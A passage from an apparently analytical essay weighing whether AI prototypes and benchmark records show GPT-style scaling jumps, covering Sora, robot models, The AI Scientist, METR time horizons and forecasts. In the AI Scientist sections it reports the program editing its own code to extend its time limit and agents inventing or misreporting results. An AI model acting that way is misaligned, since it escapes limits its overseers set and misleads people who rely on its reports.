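The first Sora could generate clips of up to a minute. Objects sometimes persisted while out of view, which OpenAI attributes to scaling up training. The technical report showed the same scene generated with a base amount of compute, 4 times that amount and 32 times that amount. A dog in the snow was barely recognisable at the base amount but looked like film at 32 times. This is better evidence for scaling than most prototypes have, although it consists of pictures rather than measurements.

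OpenAI said Sora 2, released in September 2025, might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video". It added speech and sound effects and could follow instructions across several camera shots. Earlier models tended to break the laws of physics to match the prompt, so a missed basketball shot might end with the ball teleporting into the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball bounced off the backboard. Language models took more than four years to go from GPT-1 to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so if OpenAI's labels were accurate, video progressed more than twice as fast. But OpenAI sells the model, and its announcement supports the labels with selected clips and gives no success rates.

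OpenAI withdrew the Sora app on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launching it. The app was free at launch, and the company's only plan for revenue was to charge some users for extra videos when demand exceeded the available compute. The withdrawal notice gives no reason. A company can close a product because it costs too much to run or because it wants the chips for something else, and neither reason would mean that the model had stopped improving.

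Comparing Sora with its rivals makes it easier to separate the technology from the business. Google's Veo 3 generated video with matching sound in May 2025, four months before Sora 2, and the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance also released strong video models. Several companies therefore reached a similar level in about two years. A forecaster could easily have predicted both a capability jump for video, which happened, and that Sora would become a lasting product like ChatGPT, which did not.

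Sora appears to have met most of the six conditions. Video is plentiful, predicting it is hard enough to use a great deal of compute, and OpenAI was willing to pay. The remaining conditions are hard to check because OpenAI did not disclose the size, training compute or design changes of either model. Scale was probably a major cause of the improvement, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

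### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a single network trained to control robots across many tasks. Physical Intelligence called its own work a GPT-1 moment and Jim Fan claimed a GPT-2 moment, but both claims date from 2026, so it is too early to score them. Physical Intelligence's results since its first model, π0, in October 2024 do show its rate of progress before it used the GPT-1 label.

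π0 could fold laundry and clear tables after training on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In April 2025 its successor, π0.5, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it still made plenty of mistakes. In the company's tests, performance in new homes rose with the number of homes in the training data. After about 100, it came close to that of a model trained in the test home itself. In November 2025 a later version, π*0.6, learned from its own practice and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours in one stretch.

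Those gains are large for thirteen months, but a robot that fails half as often may still need human supervision. The last improvement also came as much from a new learning method as from scale.

Generalist, a rival company, has made the most direct attempt to show that robots improve with scale as GPT models did. In November 2025 it announced GEN-0, trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, about 27 times as much as π0. It reported that prediction error fell as a power law with more data. Models with about a billion parameters stopped absorbing new data, while those with seven billion kept improving. If other teams can reproduce this, robots will meet two conditions that looked doubtful: a training objective that keeps absorbing data and a measure that improves smoothly with scale. But Generalist measured error in predicting the next action, and loss was already a poor guide to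 arithmetic ability in GPT-3. Nobody has yet published a reliable way to predict a robot's success at tasks from that error.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0 in their own laboratory without further training, and it succeeded in roughly 20 to 50% of attempts at simple tasks. That is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but far below the performance shown in the demonstration videos.

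### The AI Scientist in 2024

This section discusses The AI Scientist at greatest length because its makers stated the general expectation of improvement most clearly and outsiders have tested both the system and its successors.

Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist in August 2024. A user supplied working machine-learning code, and the program proposed ideas, altered the code, ran experiments and wrote a paper for about $15. The company announced "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery" but also listed flaws: the program could not see its own graphs, sometimes compared its method unfairly with others, and had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the program tried to edit its own code to extend the limit. Sakana expected all the flaws to improve, "likely dramatically", as the underlying models did.

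Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first thorough independent test of the program. They asked it for ways to make recommendation software use less energy, after spending about 15 hours preparing code in the format it required. It produced ten ideas, and they added two of their own. The program checked for novelty mostly by searching for matching keywords, and it labeled all twelve ideas as new, including several that textbooks and published papers already described.

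Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One manuscript claimed success for a method although it only reduced training time from 116 seconds to 115 and used more memory. Another experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. The median manuscript cited five sources, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

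Sakana had reported that its automated reviewer rated some of the program's papers a "Weak Accept" at a top conference. In the test by Beel and colleagues, the same reviewer rejected all seven of the program's papers. Those rejections may not reflect good judgement, because it also rejected nine of ten papers by humans, including four that conferences had accepted, and human reviewers had rejected the one it accepted.

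Their test used one small dataset, one topic and GPT-4o as the underlying model, and the system might have done better on a different topic. They compared its output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. But the whole batch had cost only $42, and they regarded the flaws as technical hurdles. They forecast that future versions would reliably produce high-quality manuscripts with little supervision. This was nearly the same forecast as the company's, although they had documented the failures more carefully than anyone else.

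### One paper in three

An improved version needed no starting code. It ran experiments in a branching search, keeping only the most promising line at each stage. In 2025 the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that three of the 43 papers were AI-generated but not which ones.

One of the three papers scored 6.33 on average, above the workshop's usual threshold, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team withdrew the highest-scoring paper as planned before the organisers made a final decision, so they could in theory still have rejected it. The team's own reviewers found none of the three good enough for the main conference.

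The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference 32%. If three ordinary workshop papers each have an independent 70% chance, the probability that no more than one gets in is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 0.22

One success in three is therefore a somewhat poor result for this workshop, but three papers are too few to show that the program was worse than the average human author. They also don't give a success rate for its unfiltered output, because Lu and colleagues picked out the most promising results by hand at each stage. They argue, correctly, that this did not alter the papers, and that without the filtering the same three would have appeared among others at greater cost. But a user who wants one decent paper also has to pay for someone to find it.

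Choosing a workshop that invited papers on ideas that had not worked also helped. The paper that passed review reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining what they had learned. Sakana defends publishing negative results, and science does need them, but they are also the easiest kind of result for a program that has trouble making its ideas work.

Other developers reported acceptances around the same time. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes Carl, a system from the company Autoscience, which got three of four papers past double-blind reviewers, with varying amounts of human input. Sakana, a competitor, writes that what appear to be some of the same submissions went to a track with deliberately low requirements. The firm Intology said that the main ACL conference accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, in 2025, with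 humans helping to prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. If so, Zochi met a higher standard than The AI Scientist had. None of these reports establishes an acceptance rate, because developers can generate papers cheaply and need not disclose how many others they submitted.

### A trend line drawn by a machine

The forecast in *Nature* rests partly on a graph. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with language models released between 2023 and 2025 and had an automated reviewer score the papers. Scores rose with the model's release date, which accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Lu and colleagues say that this "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable.

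The reviewer is the obvious weak point. On papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers it accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects.) But it reached this figure by making the opposite mistakes:

| Reviewer | Accepts papers the conference rejected | Rejects papers the conference accepted |
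|---|---|---|
| Humans | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |

Leniency matters a lot when most papers are bad. Suppose a program writes 100 papers, of which ten deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the automated reviewer accepts about eight of the ten and 47 of the other 90, so only about 15% of the papers it accepts deserve acceptance. The reviewer that Beel and colleagues tested had been far too harsh, so no single adjustment would correct both.

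A lenient reviewer can still detect a trend if it is equally lenient toward old and new models. But a language model acting as reviewer may be more lenient toward newer models because they write more polished prose. The graph therefore doesn't show whether the research improved or only the writing, and each point is an average of only three or six papers.

Sakana AI calls the trend a "scaling law", but the graph's horizontal axis shows dates. Between 2023 and 2025, laboratories changed the size of their models, the training data, the training methods and how long the models reason before answering, so a later date reflects all of these changes. The graph is evidence that The AI Scientist improves when other companies improve their models, but it provides little evidence about whether scale is the cause.

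In one test, the developers varied compute directly by letting the program explore between 5 and 30 versions of its experiments for each paper. Scores rose, but by less than one point on the reviewer's scale. The reviewer rated the newest models' papers, on average, close to borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Peer review by strangers is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried "shadow evaluations." They gave an agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. One or more of each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the result.

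One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the expected data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for its own inference, and paid access to GPUs.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, got disappointing results and abandoned them. The agent with the persona question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, and when they failed, concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this a "huge leap".

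Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent drafts to automated reviewers, whose objections often matched those the human experts later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with another approach. Both agents had spent less than half of their credit when they finished, so a larger budget probably would not have helped.

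In the engineering, the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers had to fix. Twelve of the study's collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and the group gave a median probability of 30% to a verdict of weak accept or better. Of the eleven who predicted whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, nine expected that they would. Specialists were therefore too pessimistic about the agents' ability to get code to run. In early 2025, The AI Scientist had failed to run five of twelve much simpler experiments.

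The specific forecasts by Lu and colleagues have held up rather well. They expected many implementation and debugging problems to go away in the near term, but were unsure about false statements and creative leaps. In the 2026 test, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every instance before it reached a paper. The remaining problems were mostly poor judgement about which experiment would be convincing and when to abandon an idea. A forecaster who predicted improvement in "AI research" as a single ability would have missed this uneven progress.

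Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They also could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. A second run on the table question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, although that agent did find real data to work with and used up its credit in just over two days. The researchers may also have favoured their own way of answering the question, though that bias would have to be large to have changed the verdict, which was "strong reject".

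### Newer claims

Google Cloud researchers reported much better results two months later. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that their system beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 problems, by an average of 25.2% across the problems, and that its papers outscored accepted conference papers. The researchers also say that all 1,814 references they checked existed, which would be a large improvement on the program that Beel and colleagues tested.

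These claims are compatible with the rejections, because the tasks differ. Each of the 107 problems came from a recent paper and had a number to beat, so the system could always measure its progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer. Automated reviewers gave the papers their high marks, and one of the two, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient tool in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. The developers ran the comparisons themselves, and independent retests of improved Transformers suggest that some of the 86 wins will shrink or disappear.

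*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana's next system, which lets human researchers take part again but can also work alone. The team used a development version, with humans taking part, to produce one paper, which the ALIFE 2026 conference on artificial life accepted. Because humans were involved, the acceptance can't show what the system would have achieved by itself.

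Two years after the launch, this line of work has progressed from code that often crashed to experiments that nearly always run. That may already amount to a capability jump on problems with a clear score, but there is no good evidence of one on open questions. On the checklist, the program has had funding throughout, but it has no training objective of its own, its only smooth measure is an unreliable reviewer, and Sakana has redesigned the system twice. The budget is also hard to judge, because The AI Scientist runs on models that are already among the most expensive to train.

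### Two contrasts outside the rule

The first self-driving cars and AlphaFold show how slowly and how quickly, respectively, a prototype can progress. However, nobody said that scale alone would be enough to finish developing the cars, and AlphaFold's makers did not promise this for their system either.

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross about 142 miles of desert. The best entrant got a little over seven miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Anyone extrapolating from that jump in capability would have expected driverless taxis within a few years. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years.

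Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the desert race. By April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, so the technology did eventually work. The delay came largely from rare events. A car that handles 99.9% of situations correctly still fails in one of every thousand, and each failure can kill someone. The developers also couldn't let the car fail freely in traffic to learn from its mistakes, as the makers of a chatbot could. Kitchen robots have a milder version of the same problem.

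AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, improved sharply between its first and second versions. The first version beat all its rivals at a biennial blind test in 2018, but its typical score on the hardest class of proteins was about 60 out of 100. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on that class and 92 overall, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. Biologists adopted it almost immediately, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

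The improvement came mainly from a new design rather than more compute. The first version used one network to estimate distances between parts of a protein and then a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. DeepMind replaced this with a new network, built around attention, that produced the shape directly. Training used roughly 170,000 known structures, which laboratories had accumulated over decades, and took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. A forecaster who checked AlphaFold 1 against the GPT conditions would have rated it poorly for its limited data and unsettled design, and would have been badly wrong about the outcome. But AlphaFold had an exact, trusted score for every attempt, so its developers could tell at once whether a new idea had worked, unlike the agents answering open research questions.

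### Outcomes

| Case | Expectation stated | Capability jump within about three years? | Main cause of progress | Conditions missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | May 2022 | Yes for general models, no for Gato itself | Models first trained on text and images | Data, design |
| Auto-GPT | April 2023 | Yes | Better underlying models, including training to reason and use tools | Own objective and data |
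| Sora | February 2024 | Yes, though the product closed | Probably scale, with undisclosed changes | Design unknown |
| Robot foundation models | 2025–2026 | Too early | More data, new ways of learning | Data, smooth measure |
| The AI Scientist | August 2024 | For engineering yes, for open questions not yet | Better underlying models and two redesigns | Own objective, budget, smooth measure, design |
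| Self-driving cars (contrast) | — | No, about 15 years to public service | Long engineering effort | Smooth measure, data on rare events |
| AlphaFold (contrast) | — | Yes, in two years | Redesign | Data, design |

Of the five cases that meet the rule, two to four were jumps, depending on whether systems distantly related to Gato count and whether running experiments counts as doing research. Two out of five is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. Four out of five is 80%, with an interval from about 28% to 99%. This range is so wide that the cases add little to what a forecaster could have guessed without them.

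The true uncertainty is larger still, since the cases are not independent. Auto-GPT, The AI Scientist and many of the robot models use language models from a handful of laboratories. Several prototypes improved when those models did, and a slowdown would have affected them all. Five such successes would therefore be closer in evidential weight to one independent success than to five.

Only Sora has a good chance of meeting the full claim implied by the label "GPT-1", which is that a large gain will come soon and that scale will cause it. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm whether Sora meets it. The other prototypes that led to something useful did so after their developers or others changed the method.

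## Benchmark records: from first successes to near-complete scores

The case histories of prototypes are few, and each depends on a judgement about whether people could really use the later system. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, provide more cases and require less judgement. Developers report benchmark scores for most new models, so it is easy to see how long the best systems took to go from a poor score to a good one.

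The table shows the time from each test's first published score to its first score above 50% and its first score above 90%. MMLU and MATH are older tests, included for comparison. MMLU is the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, and MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix reported bugs in real software. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions written by experts in many subjects, and FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The first two ARC-AGI tests are puzzles with coloured grids, and the third consists of small games that come without instructions.

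| Benchmark | First score | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20%, mid-2020 | about 4½ years | about 5½ years | Different hidden puzzle sets |
| MMLU | 44%, September 2020 | 15 months | 39 months | Last score used 32 sampled answers per question |
| MATH | 7%, March 2021 | 15 months | 42 months | Last score is for a subset of 500 problems |
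| SWE-bench | 1.96%, October 2023 | just over a year | 30 months | 500 checked tasks replaced the original 2,294 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10%, January 2025 | 6 months | not by early 2026 | The 50% score covers text questions only, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5%, March 2025 | 9 months | 85% after 11 months | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | within 14 months | 14 months | 43 corrected problems replaced the original 50 |
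| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | under 6 months | under 6 months | The 90% score needed different software around the model |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked most of the scores on them. Many of the other late scores are developers' own claims.

Scores on seven of the eight tests passed 50% within 15 months. If a capability jump means a rise from below 10% to above 50% within three years, all six tests that started below 10% had one. No other evidence about AI prototypes gives such a high rate, so it matters a great deal how these tests were selected and what their scores measure.

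### A test that stayed hard for four years

ARC-AGI-1 is the exception in the table, and language models did even worse on it than the table suggests, because the 20% in 2020 came from a program written specially for the puzzles. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% that year and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, so four years of larger models and more data had barely improved scores on this test.

In December 2024 a test version of o3, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computing power per puzzle, it scored 87.5%. Someone who said in 2020 that language models were at the GPT-1 stage on these puzzles would have been right about the eventual result, but the forecast would have failed if it had a three-year deadline. Training larger models in the old way had not been enough, and the breakthrough came from a new way of training and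 more computation at the time of answering.

Programs also did poorly for years on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether they can tell what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. Researchers proposed the challenge in 2011, and in a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 a fine-tuned language model scored 90%.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

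Scores on different benchmarks can't be joined into one long trend, since scores start near zero on each new test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, addresses this by rating tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve can be written as

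P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work without help. A success rate of 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

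| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

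The first four rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

The horizon has grown rapidly wherever the trend line begins, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over three years, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 50, 330 and 5,000.

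### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks. Suppose a test includes ten 16-hour tasks. With b = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about five of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon between six and seven. Luck alone often changes such a result by one or two tasks, so the test could easily fail to show a doubling of the horizon. In May 2026 METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

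The human times for the longest tasks are also poorly supported. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, so the others rely on estimates. For these reasons, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Lee (2026) says in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration that winter could have been a statistical artefact.

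Changing the set of tasks alters the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR moved to the January version, its estimate for one release of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the two versions using seven models that METR had measured on both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though with only seven models, the 95% interval runs from almost exactly twofold to 2.6-fold. The 2.3-fold estimate would account for much of the fall in the post-2023 doubling time, from 165 days to 131.

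Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models was in this easier range.

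Some critics reject the human baseline altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the sample of people was very small and biased towards METR's own circle, and that the tasks are too artificial to be much evidence about real work. Problems with the sample would affect the number of hours more than the direction of the trend. If every human time were twice the true value, correcting the error would halve all the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. But a bias that grows with task length would distort the trend too.

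In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. This roughly agrees with the earlier data, since growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would be a doubling every four months.

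Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kirgis and colleagues found the same weakness when agents had to choose their own research experiments.

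### Which tests make the list

Benchmark designers have good reason to build tests that models fail but might soon pass. Developers cannot use a test to compare current models if all of them already pass it, and they have no progress to report if every model scores zero on it for ten years. The famous benchmarks are therefore mostly ones on which models were about to improve. The table has the same selection bias, so its rate of six jumps in six should not be applied to prototypes in general.

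The results are less dramatic in a larger sample. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. The sample excludes benchmarks that developers did not report, so the saturation rate among all published benchmarks may be lower.

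Developers also train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks also work best with such tasks, because automatic scoring costs little. The table is therefore a fair guide to prototypes that prove theorems or fix software, which can improve through this kind of practice, but a much poorer guide to those whose results take months to judge.

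### Errors, leaks and changes of software

SWE-bench shows how a score can rise for reasons other than skill. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 checked tasks that it had helped create. Of the 138 tasks that models most often failed, the audit found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

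That makes at least 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the set. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution a model found on its own, a model that didn't remember the expected answers could score at most about 84%. Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the flawed tests presumably accept certain correct solutions, but a score this high is also consistent with the model remembering the expected answers. Neither possibility casts much doubt on the climb from 2% to 50%, which most programmers could confirm from their own work.

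Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set in September. The 5% score from July 2025 was on the old version, so the gain of more than 90 points compares results from two different tests. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. But fewer than half the problems had errors, so a model able to solve about 97% of them would still have scored far above 5%.

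GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, each with a different harness (the program that passes the model the state of the game and carries out its moves). It scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that let it manage its memory using features OpenAI had designed.

The lower score is the right one for measuring progress because it uses the same harness as the earlier results. With that harness, the best score went from 0.5% in March to 30% in July and 62.7% in September, which is still one of the fastest rises on record. The higher score matters to users, who can run the model with whatever software works best. However, the 37 points between the two scores came entirely from the software around the model, and a chart that joined March's score to the 99.9% would make them look like an improvement in the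 model itself.

### High scores and useful products

According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. The gap between benchmark scores and usefulness has narrowed since then, and new data from inside AI companies give some idea of how much remains.

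OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success on these tasks doubled or better in seven months, so the improvement on benchmarks is at least partly real. But in October the agents still failed at more than half of the 2–4 hour tasks, even though a model released a month earlier had a time horizon of about a week on METR's tests. Results also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models.

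In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used a stricter standard of 80% success. He estimates that AI meets this standard on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data imply nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR's testers were new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates are for people working on a project they already know. An expert may be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. Dividing by ten still leaves a threefold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. His figure for OpenAI is also approximate, because it includes an adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

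Some weaknesses that annoy users hardly affect test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did very well on benchmarks, but Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems and still misunderstand what the user wanted. Benchmark tasks state exactly what to do, so they rarely test for such misunderstandings.

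### Whether scale caused the gains

To attribute the rise in scores to scale, a forecaster needs to know each model's training compute and performance. Costa searched the public record for both, covering 62 notable AI systems with data up to August 2026. For performance, he looked for 50% time horizons on METR's current scale.

| | Both | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
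| Open-weight models (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a score on METR's current scale. That scale covers only closed models, whose developers increasingly keep the details needed to estimate compute secret. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish those details. None of the 2026 closed models in Costa's sample had a compute estimate.

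Even a perfect line through seven points would not settle the matter, because compute was only one of several things that changed from older models to newer ones, as with The AI Scientist's rising review scores. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's collection came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa chose his sample by hand and does not claim it is complete.

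METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with inside access, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration, and attributed most of it to researchers' use of AI. Growing compute could still account for much of the progress that was already under way, because the finding concerns only the acceleration.

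Outsiders could fill part of the gap by testing more open-weight models. METR tested DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 Thinking and several others in 2025, but on its older scale. Testing a few dozen open-weight models on the current tasks would give forecasters many more systems with both figures. Families that come in several sizes, like the eight GPT-3 models, would be especially useful.

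## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

The fast rise in benchmark scores does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Since 2020, people have published many AI forecasts with numbers and dates, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Some forecasters extended the GPT trend, some entered tournaments, and others wrote scenarios or yearly lists of predictions. Few started from a single prototype, but all tried to predict how far and how soon AI would improve.

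### Extending the GPT trend

The most direct extrapolation is *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020). Finnveden plotted the benchmark results of the eight GPT-3 models against their loss. For most kinds of task, he fitted an S-shaped curve running from the score from random guessing up to the highest score he thought possible. He then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute each further fall in loss would take.

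Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. If developers simply made the same kind of model larger, he thought they would more likely than not reach those scores after a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase. He expected better methods and cheaper chips to greatly reduce the cost.

Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, provided the first check. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (Finnveden, 2022) reports that PaLM's average score fell right on the extrapolated curve. PaLM did better than the curve on SuperGLUE and worse on factual questions and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden found the result slightly disappointing because he had expected two years of better methods to lift the scores above the curve.

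A year later he added GPT-4, using an outside estimate that put its compute at about 65 times GPT-3's. It scored above the curve on one benchmark, below it on two and close to it on a fourth, so its average was again on trend. But this is an imperfect test of the 2020 forecast, because OpenAI had reported only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he was following. He had also redrawn the curves using the newer scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts more progress for the same compute.

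In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would happen by 2027, and that it could be enough for AGI. He expected it to come from more compute, better algorithms and what he called "unhobbling", which included letting models use tools and reason at length.

A large jump in test performance did follow. On the common capability scale described in the first section, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR's 50% time horizon rose about 200-fold between March 2023 and February 2026.

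Larger pretraining runs alone do not account for the jump. Much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before answering. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, the model that most directly continued the earlier approach of scaling up pretraining. Aschenbrenner had included changes of this kind among his causes, so the shift is consistent with his forecast, though it is evidence against the view that the jump would come from a larger GPT-4.

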